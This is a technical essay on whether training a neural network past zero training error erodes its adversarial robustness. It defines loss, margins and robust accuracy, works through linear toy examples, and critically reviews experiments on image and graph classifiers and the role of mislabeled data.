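# Average loss and worst-case robustness when a neural network keeps training

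## What average loss measures and what it leaves out

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called its weights. A classifier network takes an input such as a photograph and returns a score for each possible label. Training adjusts the weights, step by step, to lower a penalty called the loss, averaged over labelled examples. This produces very accurate networks, but an attacker can fool them. In 2013 researchers found that changes to an image can make an accurate network give a wrong answer even when the changes are too small for a person to notice. Robustness here means resistance to changes chosen to cause a mistake.

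The average loss on the training examples usually keeps falling long after the network labels all of them correctly, and engineers often continue training. Published experiments disagree on whether this extra training makes a network easier or harder to fool. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but some arises because people use the same name for different measurements, so the definitions need care.

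### Loss, margin and robust accuracy

The network gives each class $k$ a raw score $z_k$, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the cross-entropy loss on an example with correct class $y$ is $-\log p_y$. A probability of 0.5 on the correct class gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.99 gives 0.01, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The average loss is the mean over a set of unmodified examples. The optimizer lowers this average on the training data. The average on held-out data, meaning examples kept out of training, estimates the loss on new inputs from the same source, and it can rise while the training average falls.

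The loss depends on the logits only through one number, the lead of the correct class over all the others combined:

$$m = z_y - \log \sum_{j \neq y} e^{z_j}, \qquad \text{loss} = \log(1 + e^{-m}).$$

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, call $m$ the logit margin. "Logit lead" is a safer name, because the margin that matters for robustness is a distance between inputs.

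To define that distance, suppose an attacker may add a change $\delta$ to an input $x$, subject to $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is meaningful only for a stated norm. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so a small L-infinity budget still allows a small change to every pixel at once. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, uses budgets of 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so changing each by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget.

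An adversarial example is an input changed within the budget so that the network answers wrongly although the correct answer is unchanged. The margin of an input is the distance, in a stated norm, to the nearest point where the network's decision changes. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, give it a sign, positive when the network is right and negative when it is wrong, which is convenient. Robust accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$ is then

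$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\text{the network answers } y_i \text{ on } x_i + \delta \text{ for every } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon\,\big],$$

or, ties aside, the share of examples with a signed margin above $\varepsilon$. An example that the network already gets wrong with no attack counts as a failure. Replace the yes-or-no test with a loss and the result is adversarial risk, the quantity that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed to minimise directly:

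$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \text{loss}(x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Older papers do not all agree on what counts as a successful attack. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) separates three definitions, in which the changed input must change the network's prediction, receive an answer that differs from the original input's true label, or receive an answer that differs from its own true label. The definitions agree when the network classifies the original input correctly and the budget is too small to change the true label. Image work usually meets these conditions, and a paper that departs from them counts different events as successful attacks.

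Computing robust accuracy exactly is infeasible for a large network, since the problem is NP-hard even with a single layer. Researchers instead estimate it by attacking the network and counting the examples it still classifies correctly. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the input in small steps that raise the loss, moving it back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. AutoAttack, introduced by Croce and Hein (2020) in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, runs four complementary attacks in turn, two of them improved versions of PGD, each on the examples that the earlier attacks failed to break. An attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*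 (2026) still uses the same definition and four attacks, with the same caveat. By contrast, any particular attack underestimates adversarial risk, and the gap can be large, as Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*.

### Average over what, worst case over what

Robust accuracy takes the worst case over perturbations and then averages over examples. People often call it "worst-case performance", but that describes only how it treats perturbations. The choice between worst case and average for perturbations is independent of the same choice for examples.

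| | Average over perturbations | Worst case over perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| **Average over examples** | $\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_\delta\,[\text{loss}]$: performance under random noise | $\mathbb{E}_x \max_\delta\,[\text{loss}]$: adversarial risk; with a yes-or-no loss, one minus robust accuracy |
| **Worst case over examples** | $\max_x \mathbb{E}_\delta\,[\text{loss}]$: the example that random noise hurts most | $\max_x \max_\delta\,[\text{loss}]$: any example, any allowed change; the smallest margin in the set belongs here |

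With a budget of zero the two columns merge, and the top row becomes the plain average loss.

In high dimension, a classifier can be much more robust to random noise than to worst-case perturbations. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proves that for a linear classifier the ratio between the two is proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates. For a CIFAR-10 image, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. Good performance under random noise is therefore weak evidence of robustness to attacks. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) defines an intermediate objective that ignores a chosen small fraction of the perturbations around each input and takes the worst of the rest.

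Average loss doesn't show which examples have high loss. *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (2016) compares training on the average loss with training on the loss of the worst training example. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, a maximum below 1 guarantees that the network gets every training example right, whereas an average below 1 guarantees only that it gets at least one right. Neither loss accounts for an attacker, so a network could do well on its hardest unmodified training image and still misclassify an easy one after a tiny perturbation.

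Worst-subgroup loss is measured differently, by averaging the loss within each group and taking the highest average. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where waterbirds mostly appeared over water. On held-out images, the network reached 97.3% average accuracy but only 60.0% on its worst group, despite 100% training accuracy on that group. This is a serious failure, and some training objectives target it, but it occurred on unperturbed images. Applying evidence about subgroups to adversarial examples therefore needs a further argument.

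### Why the loss keeps falling after the last mistake

If a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying all its logits by some $c > 1$ lowers the loss on every example. The probability of the correct class $y$ is $1/(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-(z_y - z_j)})$, where $z_j$ is the logit for class $j$. Because the correct logit is the largest, every difference $z_y - z_j$ is positive, so the multiplication increases each difference and raises this probability. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) states this result as a theorem, which applies to both linear and nonlinear classifiers.

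Scaling up all the logits by the same factor doesn't change any decision, because the largest logit is still the largest at every input, attacked or clean. Every margin therefore stays the same, and so does robust accuracy at every budget. A network can scale up its logits by increasing the weights in its last layer, so some of the fall in training loss after it makes its last training mistake can carry no information about robustness.

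On small arithmetic tasks, scaling up the logits can account for nearly all of the weight updates for a time. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 113, without regularization (any added pressure that keeps weights small), and compared each gradient with the direction that only scales up the logits. Once training accuracy reached 100%, that direction dominated the updates. When they removed it from the gradient, the networks generalised to held-out sums much sooner, so the scaling had been displacing more useful changes. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) likewise traces most of the delay in generalisation under cross-entropy to the scale of the logits. These are toy tasks on which memorising is easy, and the proportion could well be different in a large image classifier.

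Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, caps the growth. Barron and colleagues trained on a similar arithmetic task with adaptive optimizers of the Adam family. The logit lead kept climbing unless they used weight decay, which made it level off near a value set by a small constant in the optimizer, about 18.4 at the usual setting. They also report that in standard 32-bit software the computed loss rounds to exactly zero once the lead passes about 16.6, although the true loss is still positive.

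### The direction in which the weights grow

Further training makes a network's weights larger and also changes their direction. If the weights only grew, further training would matter little for robustness. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out which direction the weights approach in the simplest case, and much of the later theory starts from their result.

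The setting is a linear classifier that answers with the sign of $w^\top x$, on data that some such classifier can separate without error. The loss is logistic, which is cross-entropy for two classes, or any other smooth decreasing loss with the same exponential tail. Gradient descent runs with a small enough fixed step size from any starting point. Then after $t$ steps

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat{w} = \arg\min_w \|w\|_2^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ y_i\, w^\top x_i \ge 1 \text{ for all } i,$$

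where the remainder $\rho(t)$ grows at most like $\log\log t$. The length of $w$ goes to infinity and its direction converges to that of $\hat{w}$, the separator with the largest minimum L2 margin on the training set. (This is the solution a hard-margin support vector machine finds on purpose.) Neither the margin nor the norm appears in the loss. This is the standard case of implicit bias, the tendency of a training algorithm to reach one kind of solution among the many that fit the data.

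When $w$ is long, an example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to $e^{-y w^\top x}$, so the examples with the lowest scores, those nearest the boundary, contribute exponentially more than the rest. Eventually they alone determine the direction of each step. The training loss falls like $1/t$, but the shortfall from the best margin shrinks only like $1/\log t$, so halving the shortfall means roughly squaring the number of steps.

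The theorem implies that training a linear model longer makes it more robust to L2 attacks on the most exposed training point. It does not cover the average margin, and Wu and Yu found that on images of handwritten digits the average margin fell while the minimum rose. It also does not cover networks with several nonlinear layers, which need a separate theory. The restriction to the L2 norm matters too, as the next example shows.

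### One run, two norms

Let every input be $x = y \cdot (1, 0.1, \dots, 0.1)$, where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and 0.1 appears 100 times. The first coordinate is a strong signal, and the other hundred are weaker copies of it. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) analyses a noisy version of this setup, in which the strong signal is sometimes wrong. Here it is always right, so the weaker copies can lower the loss but cannot improve accuracy.

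A linear classifier starts at $w = (1, 0, \dots, 0)$. Every example pushes the weights in the same direction, $(1, 0.1, \dots, 0.1)$, so gradient descent moves $w$ to $(1+\tau,\, 0.1\tau, \dots, 0.1\tau)$, with $\tau$ growing from zero. The score $y\,w^\top x$ is $1 + 2\tau$. The classifier's margin is this score divided by the norm of $w$ that is dual to the attacker's norm, as *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) explains. The dual norm is the L2 length of $w$ for L2 attacks and the sum of the absolute weights, here $1 + 11\tau$, for L-infinity attacks.

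| τ | Average training loss | Clean accuracy | L2 margin | L-infinity margin | Adversarial risk, L-infinity budget 0.2 | Robust accuracy, same budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.313 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.371 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.049 | 100% | 1.34 | 0.25 | 0.437 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.00012 | 100% | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.693 | exact tie |
| 10 | 0.0000000008 | 100% | 1.41 | 0.19 | 1.463 | 0% |

The L2 margin rises towards its maximum of $\sqrt{2}$, as the theorem requires, while the L-infinity margin falls by four fifths. With an L-infinity budget of 0.2, robust accuracy is 100% until $\tau$ passes 4 and zero after that, although adversarial risk rises from the first step. With an L2 budget of 1.2, robust accuracy is zero at the start and 100% from about $\tau = 0.3$. The training loss and clean accuracy don't show that the run is gaining robustness in L2 and losing it in L-infinity.

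The winning attack moves every coordinate by 0.2 against the label. The strong coordinate shrinks from 1 to 0.8, and each faint one flips from 0.1 to −0.1. At the start the faint coordinates have no weight, so the flip does no harm. At $\tau = 10$ the strong coordinate contributes 8.8 to the score and the faint ones together contribute −10, so the answer changes. The attack has an L2 length of about 2.01, well outside an L2 budget of 1.2. Random noise would almost never change the answer. Of the $2^{101}$ ways to move each coordinate up or down by 0.2, only 5,051 change it at $\tau = 10$ for a given input, a chance of about two in $10^{27}$.

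The run is also slow. At a step size of 1, reaching $\tau = 1$ takes about ten steps, $\tau = 4$ about 4,000 and $\tau = 10$ more than 600 million. The last row assumes exact arithmetic. Its logit lead is 21, but standard 32-bit software rounds the loss to zero when the lead reaches 16.6, near $\tau = 7.8$. The damage to L-infinity robustness has already occurred by then.

The starting point was chosen to show the effect. It has the best L-infinity margin any classifier could have on this data, so that margin could only get worse. If training started from all-zero weights, the weights would point along $(1, 0.1, \dots, 0.1)$ from the first step, and neither margin would change after that. If all the weight started spread evenly over the faint coordinates, both margins would improve. The example therefore proves that the margins in the two norms can move in opposite directions during one run,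 but it doesn't estimate how often they do in practice. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) recommends deciding what kind of perturbation to guard against before choosing a norm.

A different optimizer would also have changed the outcome. Faghri and colleagues show that on separable data, coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the steepest gradient, converges to the separator with the largest L-infinity margin. In the example, it would adjust only the first weight and keep that margin at 1.00. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) summarises earlier proofs that Adam, an optimizer widely used in deep learning, has two possible limits. With its small stability constant held fixed, Adam converges to the same L2 solution as gradient descent. Without the constant, it maximises a margin that favours equal weights on all 101 coordinates in the example,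 and the L-infinity margin would fall to 0.11. Changing the training inputs also changes the result. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves that gradient descent on attacked inputs converges to yet another direction, which depends on the attacker's budget.

### Three meanings of continued training

"Training longer" needs a reference point, and the literature uses three.

One is zero training error. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) called the period after it the terminal phase of training. The theorem above and the argument about scaling up the logits both describe this period.

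Continued training can also be defined as starting at the lowest held-out loss, where a practitioner using early stopping would stop. This can happen long before training error reaches zero. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network, the usual design for images, on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Among the epochs they list, held-out loss was lowest at epoch 50, at 0.52, when the network still got 4% of its training images wrong. Training error was 0.07% at epoch 400 and had reached zero by epoch 2,000. In this run, hundreds of epochs therefore count as continued training under this definition but not under the one that starts at zero training error.

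Held-out loss more than doubled over the whole run, to 1.18, while held-out error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The theory explains both. As the weights grow, the network becomes more confident on all images, including the held-out ones it still gets wrong, and the penalty on those grows like $\log t$ even as their number shrinks. A rising held-out loss is therefore poor evidence that a classifier is getting worse, and no evidence by itself that it is getting easier to attack. Soudry and colleagues recommend watching held-out error instead. This is sound advice for accuracy, but the 101-coordinate example shows that it doesn't help with robustness.

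The third reference point is the release of a finished model. Someone may then train the network again from its existing weights, on new data, for a new purpose, or both. Sagawa and colleagues did this when they adapted a standard image network to their bird photographs. A result about the terminal phase, where the data stay fixed and only the number of steps grows, does not automatically apply to this later training.

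## The case that further training erodes robustness

Several research groups have each attacked a single network repeatedly as it trained. In the most worrying runs, accuracy on unmodified held-out data keeps improving while the same attack succeeds more and more often. An engineer who tracked only training loss and held-out accuracy would miss the loss of robustness.

### Estimating the damage from the input gradient

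Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. An attacker uses the gradient with respect to the input, $g = \nabla_x\,\text{loss}$, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each input coordinate changes. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, used it to estimate how much harm an attack can do. For a small enough change $\delta$ the loss is nearly a straight line, so

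$$\text{loss}(x+\delta) - \text{loss}(x) \approx g \cdot \delta, \qquad \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} g \cdot \delta = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_*,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the norm dual to the attacker's. An L2 attacker moves the input straight along $g$ and gains $\varepsilon$ times its length. An L-infinity attacker moves every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss and gains $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. Under random noise most of those contributions would cancel, but under attack they all add up.

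Tiny changes to each number in an input can add up to a large increase in loss. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers. If the loss has an average slope of 0.01 with respect to each number, an attack that changes each one by 0.0008 (on a scale from 0 to 1) can raise the loss by about 1.6. This lowers the probability of the correct class from 90% to about 19%.

The formula is exact only for infinitely small perturbations, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested it by training convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods and attacking them with PGD perturbations of up to 0.5% of the pixel range. The average gradient norm predicted the attack's success almost perfectly, regardless of training method. Other attacks gave different success rates but curves of the same shape. The formula's estimate is too low, however. In their later experiments, gradients at the images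 averaged only about half the size of those a short distance away, where the attack ends up.

### A CIFAR-10 run past its lowest held-out loss

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 256 pixels a side by copying neighbouring pixels. They trained a network with eight convolutional layers and attacked it with PGD, using an L-infinity budget of 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fortieth of the 8/255 that RobustBench uses.

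Test error kept falling to the end of training. Held-out cross-entropy fell at first, then rose from about epoch 40, or nearer 50 by the paper's description of the curves. The error rate under attack (one minus the measured robust accuracy) closely followed held-out cross-entropy and rose with it. On the training images, error, loss and the amount by which attacks raised the loss all kept falling. Networks from the last 20 epochs could be more accurate than those from the 20 epochs with the lowest held-out loss, but they were considerably more vulnerable to attack.

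The paper's introduction places the start of the damage at the minimum of the *training* loss, but its curves show that the training loss was still falling then. The relevant minimum was in the held-out loss. Training loss and test accuracy were therefore both misleading in this run. An engineer who stopped at the lowest held-out loss would have kept a more robust network, whereas one who followed Soudry and colleagues' advice to watch held-out error instead would have kept training.

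After about 50 epochs, the average input gradient shrank steadily on the training images but grew on the test images. The gradients on test images also scaled with the square root of the number of pixels, as they do in a network with random weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that a network learns small gradients only around its training points and returns to its original large ones elsewhere.

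There is a duller explanation for part of this. Writing the loss in terms of the logit lead $m$, as $\log(1+e^{-m})$, gives

$$\|\nabla_x\,\text{loss}\|_* = \frac{\|\nabla_x m\|_*}{1+e^{m}}.$$

On a training image that the network gets right with a large lead, the denominator is very large and the gradient almost vanishes. On a held-out image that it gets badly wrong, $m$ is negative, the denominator is close to 1, and the gradient grows with the logits. Scaling up the logits can therefore shrink gradients on the training set, enlarge them on the test set and raise the held-out loss without moving any decision boundary. This makes the gradient and loss curves weak evidence of erosion. The error rate under attack is much better evidence because it counts wrong answers, which scaling cannot produce.

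### Typical and worst-placed examples

Wu and Yu trained a logistic regression by gradient descent to tell handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. For this model, they could compute each image's L2 margin, its distance to the decision boundary, exactly. The smallest margin in the training set rose towards the best possible value, as the theorem of Soudry and colleagues predicts. But the average margin dropped sharply in the first few epochs and kept falling even after training error reached zero. It also fell on test digits, while test error never rose, so ordinary overfitting can't be the cause.

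For a linear classifier that starts from all-zero weights, the average has nowhere to go but down. Let $\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$ be the mean of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of $+1$ or $-1$. At $w = 0$ the classifier gives every example a probability of one half, so all examples pull equally hard and the first step of size $\eta$ lands on $w = \frac{\eta}{2}\mu$. The average signed L2 margin of any classifier $w$ is

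$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{y_i\, w^\top x_i}{\|w\|_2} = \frac{w^\top \mu}{\|w\|_2} \le \|\mu\|_2,$$

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with equality exactly when $w$ points along $\mu$. The first step already points that way. Every later step either keeps that direction or lowers the average. From random starting weights the average could rise first, and the argument is particular to L2, since the best direction for the average L-infinity margin is usually a different one.

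The setup therefore almost guarantees a fall in the average, and the informative part of Wu and Yu's result is the size of that fall. Whether it counts as a loss of robustness depends on the budget. Suppose there are ten training examples and, once each input is multiplied by its label, nine lie at $(5, 1)$ and one lies at $(-1, 3)$. The first step points along $(4.4, 1.2)$, and with further training the direction converges to $(1, 3)$.

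| | After the first step | In the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest L2 margin | −0.18 | 2.53 |
| Average signed L2 margin | 4.56 | 2.53 |
| Robust accuracy, L2 budget 2 | 90% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy, L2 budget 3 | 90% | 0% |

Training fixes the one misclassified example by turning the boundary towards the other nine. The number of examples on which an attacker can fool the classifier then falls from one to zero with a budget of 2, but rises from one to ten with a budget of 3. Robustness can therefore rise and fall in the same run under a single norm, whereas in the earlier example with 101 coordinates it took two norms to produce this effect. In Wu and Yu's data, most of the digits moved towards the boundary, so robust accuracy fell at the large budgets.

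Wu and Yu repeated the measurement on six models: a linear classifier, a network with one hidden layer and a small convolutional network, each on MNIST and on CIFAR-10. The average margin fell in five of them. In the sixth, the convolutional network on MNIST, it stayed between 0.94 and 1.08, a range so narrow that they doubt their estimate. For the nonlinear networks, they had to estimate distances, using 500 images at ten chosen epochs. They divided the gap between two logits by the steepest slope they found among 51,200 random points near each image.

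The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret than the digit results. Wu and Yu average the unsigned distance to the decision boundary, so a misclassified image far from the boundary raises the average. There are few such images when the task is to tell zeros from ones. On CIFAR-10, their network with one hidden layer finished at 54% accuracy, and it presumably made even more mistakes early in training. The average distance could therefore fall while robust accuracy falls, stays level or rises.

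### Graph networks, epoch by epoch

A graph neural network classifies the points in a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations, by combining each point's features with those of its neighbours. An attacker can add or delete links. In *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025) trained small two-layer graph neural networks for 300 epochs on two citation datasets, Cora and CiteSeer, and measured test accuracy with and without an attack at every epoch. They repeated each experiment ten times, and the attacker could change a number of links equal to between 10% and 40% of the graph's total.

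Clean accuracy rose and then levelled off. Attacked accuracy also rose, but it peaked and then declined while clean accuracy held steady. This is direct evidence for the erosion view because it measures accuracy under attack instead of inferring it from a gradient or a distance. Ennadir and colleagues advise stopping at the peak, where clean accuracy is already close to its final level. The largest attack changes more than 2,000 of Cora's 5,208 links, though, and it is hard to be confident that every paper's correct category still applies after that many changes.

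They also prove a bound that grows with the number of epochs. For an ordinary network with $T$ layers, trained for $t$ epochs, an attack of size $\varepsilon$ moves the output by at most

$$\gamma = \varepsilon \cdot 2^{tT} \cdot (a_1 + 2b_1)(a_2 + 2b_2)\cdots(a_T + 2b_T),$$

where $a_i$ is the norm of layer $i$'s starting weights and $b_i$ the norm of the weights that training converges to in that layer. The proof has two steps. A layer can stretch a change in its input by at most the norm of its weight matrix, so the whole network stretches it by at most the product of those norms. And if the learning rate is no larger than the theory allows, one step of gradient descent can at most roughly double a norm.

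The theorem is correct as an upper limit but explains very little, so the paper's support for erosion comes from its experiment. For two layers and 300 epochs, the factor $2^{tT}$ alone contributes about $4 \times 10^{180}$. Ennadir and colleagues note that with a small learning rate, the 2 can be replaced by a number just above 1, which makes the bound grow far more slowly. Even then, the bound rises from the first epoch, when attacked accuracy in their own experiments was still improving, so it can't predict the peak in that accuracy. It is also calculated as if every step pushed the weights as far out as possible. Yet the setup assumes that the weights converge, in which case their norms settle down while the bound keeps growing. They show that the number of epochs stops mattering in the long run if the loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, but the loss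 of a real neural network does not have that shape.

### Early layers and natural corruptions

Noise, blur, fog and poor contrast can also degrade photographs without any attacker. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied these natural corruptions and found that long training damages robustness in the layers nearest the input. They compared the features that a layer computes from a clean image with those it computes from a corrupted copy. In the early layers, the two sets of features were most similar near the start of training and then diverged, faster for stronger corruptions. In deeper layers, the similarity fluctuated without a clear trend.

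They then froze the early layers as they were at different epochs and retrained the remaining layers. When the input was perturbed, the loss changed more steeply with early layers from late in training than with those from the beginning, even though the deeper layers had been free to adapt.

Yang and colleagues propose two remedies. Early-Phase Stabilization stops updating the early layers after a chosen epoch. Asymmetric Weight Reversion trains them for a while, resets them to a saved earlier state, and then continues with a much smaller learning rate for those layers only. They tested both with ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on ImageNet-C, a version of the ImageNet photograph collection with about 15 kinds of corruption added. Accuracy rose from 39.2% with standard training to 42.5% with the first remedy and 43.1% with the second. In some settings, the remedies reduced accuracy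 on uncorrupted images. It fell by about 2.5 points when they were added to CutMix, which pastes pieces of training images together.

One of their own checks undermines the title's claim. On a smaller network, they froze the early layers at different epochs, from 0 to 40, and the benefit shrank slightly the later they froze them. Layers frozen at epoch 0 keep their random starting weights. If freezing these untrained layers helps about as much as freezing layers trained for a few epochs, the benefit can't come from protecting robustness that emerged early in training. The check does fit a simpler claim, that training the early layers to the end somewhat reduces resistance to corruption.

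Yang and colleagues found that a large, standard image network's robustness to corruptions such as fog can fade. These corruptions aren't chosen to fool a particular network, as adversarial examples are. The study ran no adversarial attacks, so it doesn't show whether adversarial robustness fades too.

### Weak attacks and loose proofs

Weak attacks probably don't explain the decline in robustness in the CIFAR-10 and graph results, although neither group ran AutoAttack at each epoch. A weak attack overestimates robustness, so it would create a false decline only if it failed more often early in training than late. An attack on the cross-entropy loss is more likely to fail late, because the gradients it follows shrink as the network grows confident, and it would then hide some of the decline.

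Wu and Yu's figures for finished networks look like an example of gradient masking. Their convolutional network on MNIST, with standard training only, apparently kept 87.5% accuracy against 1,000 steps of PGD at an L2 budget of 2. LeNet, a simpler convolutional design, kept 22.6% at the same budget after standard training, and needed adversarial training at that budget to reach 87.5%. Standard training alone is unlikely to have made the first network so robust. PGD more likely stalled because the loss had become almost flat.

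Abuduweili and Liu (2024), in *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*, trained fully connected networks with two and four layers on MNIST. They measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which no allowed change can provably alter the answer. They allowed changes with an L2 norm of at most 1. Certified accuracy rose early in training and fell later. At the end of training, the two-layer network with a width of 128 had 94.2% clean accuracy and 86.4% certified accuracy, while the four-layer network of the same width had 96.5% and 58.2%.

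This still doesn't settle the question, because the proof can weaken even when the network doesn't. The proof method, interval bound propagation, tracks the range of values each neuron could take and passes those ranges from layer to layer. Growing weights widen these ranges, so the method may fail to certify images that are in fact safe.

Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower bound. Either bound can fall during training while true robust accuracy stays the same. A decline is certain only if the upper bound late in training is below the lower bound from an earlier epoch, for the same network and perturbation budget. None of these studies measured both bounds during a single training run.

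Some recent work tracks a cheaper quantity, the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. In Abuduweili and Liu's networks it grew throughout training. It enters the guarantee as a ratio: an L2 change shorter than

$$\frac{\text{gap between the two largest logits}}{\sqrt{2} \times \text{Lipschitz constant}}$$

cannot alter the answer. Scaling up the logits multiplies the top and the bottom equally. A growing Lipschitz constant is therefore no sign of erosion unless the gap grows more slowly, and Abuduweili and Liu list the gap among the things their analysis leaves out.

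The same caution applies to newer theory. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes a model by Luo and colleagues in which the randomness of training on small batches keeps pushing up a bound on the Lipschitz constant. This contribution is never negative, but the loss gradient can push the bound down. Noisier labels also lower the bound in this model, which makes it an awkward proxy for vulnerability, because other theoretical work identifies noisy labels as a cause of adversarial examples. The review calls the behaviour of Lipschitz constants during training an open problem. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), a thesis that uses the same kind of model, tested it on a five-layer convolutional network over 200 epochs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The thesis also studied the bound, which can rise while robust accuracy stays the same.

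### Small networks, single norms and short runs

| Study | Largest network followed or tested | Kind of change | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon-Gabriel and colleagues | eight convolutional layers | L-infinity, 0.08% of pixel range | PGD |
| Wu and Yu | small convolutional network | L2 | distance, exact only for the two-class linear model |
| Ennadir and colleagues | two-layer graph network | added or deleted links | gradient-based attacks |
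| Abuduweili and Liu | four fully connected layers | L2, budget 1 | certificate |
| Yang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | noise, blur and similar | no attack |

Nobody attacked the only large network in the table. The CIFAR-10 run also exaggerates the effect because it used enlarged images, which contain 64 times as many pixels as the originals but no extra information. Vulnerability grew with the square root of the pixel count, so the enlargement alone would make the gradient norm about eight times larger. The trend may well go in the same direction at the original size, but it would matter less in practice at that tiny budget.

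Relying on a single norm is perhaps less of a problem for images than the 101-coordinate example suggests. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the gradient norms relevant to L2 and L-infinity attacks were almost exactly proportional across their CIFAR-10 networks. An image classifier spreads its sensitivity over thousands of pixels, whereas the linear example began with all its weight on one coordinate. The CIFAR-10 comparison covers small budgets, where the straight-line estimate works.

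Wu and Yu trained their nonlinear networks for 200 epochs, and the graph networks were trained for 300. These runs could also have been too short to show delayed robustness, a recovery that some experiments report long after accuracy has levelled off.

One result from language models points the other way. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of words, and the same text can usually be split into tokens in many ways. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) tests models on programming problems whose text has been split at random in unusual ways. Over the pretraining of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with seven billion weights, later checkpoints solved more problems with both the normal and the unusual splits. However, because the splits were random, this test is like those that use noise and fog. It doesn't measure worst-case robustness,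 which would require searching at every checkpoint for a split that makes the model fail.

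## Why fitting every training label can create weak points

Training data contain mistakes. If somebody has labelled a photograph of a cat as a dog, a network that trains until it fits every label must classify that photograph as a dog. This needn't hurt its accuracy much, because the network can be wrong only on that photograph and a tiny region around it, where new cat photographs will almost never land. But if the region lies within the perturbation budget of another cat photograph, an attacker can deliberately alter that photograph so that it falls inside the region.

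A network interpolates its training data when it fits every label, including the wrong ones. Statisticians call overfitting benign when a method interpolates noisy data and still predicts new data well. Wrong labels are a plausible cause of a decline in robustness late in training, because networks tend to fit them last.

### Wrong labels within an attacker's reach

The inputs that an attacker can reach from $x$ form a ball around it. Suppose that a share $\eta$ of training labels is wrong, at random, and that the ball contains $k$ training examples with the same true class as $x$. An interpolating network must give a wrong answer somewhere in the ball if at least one of those examples has a wrong label. The probability of this is $1-(1-\eta)^k$. With 5% of labels wrong, it grows quickly:

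| Training examples in the ball | Chance that at least one has a wrong label |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |

With ten times as much data, each ball contains about ten times as many examples. A method that averages over neighbours benefits, because a majority vote among 50 labels that are each 95% reliable is almost never wrong. An interpolating method has to reproduce all 50 labels, including any wrong ones, so more data can make it easier to attack.

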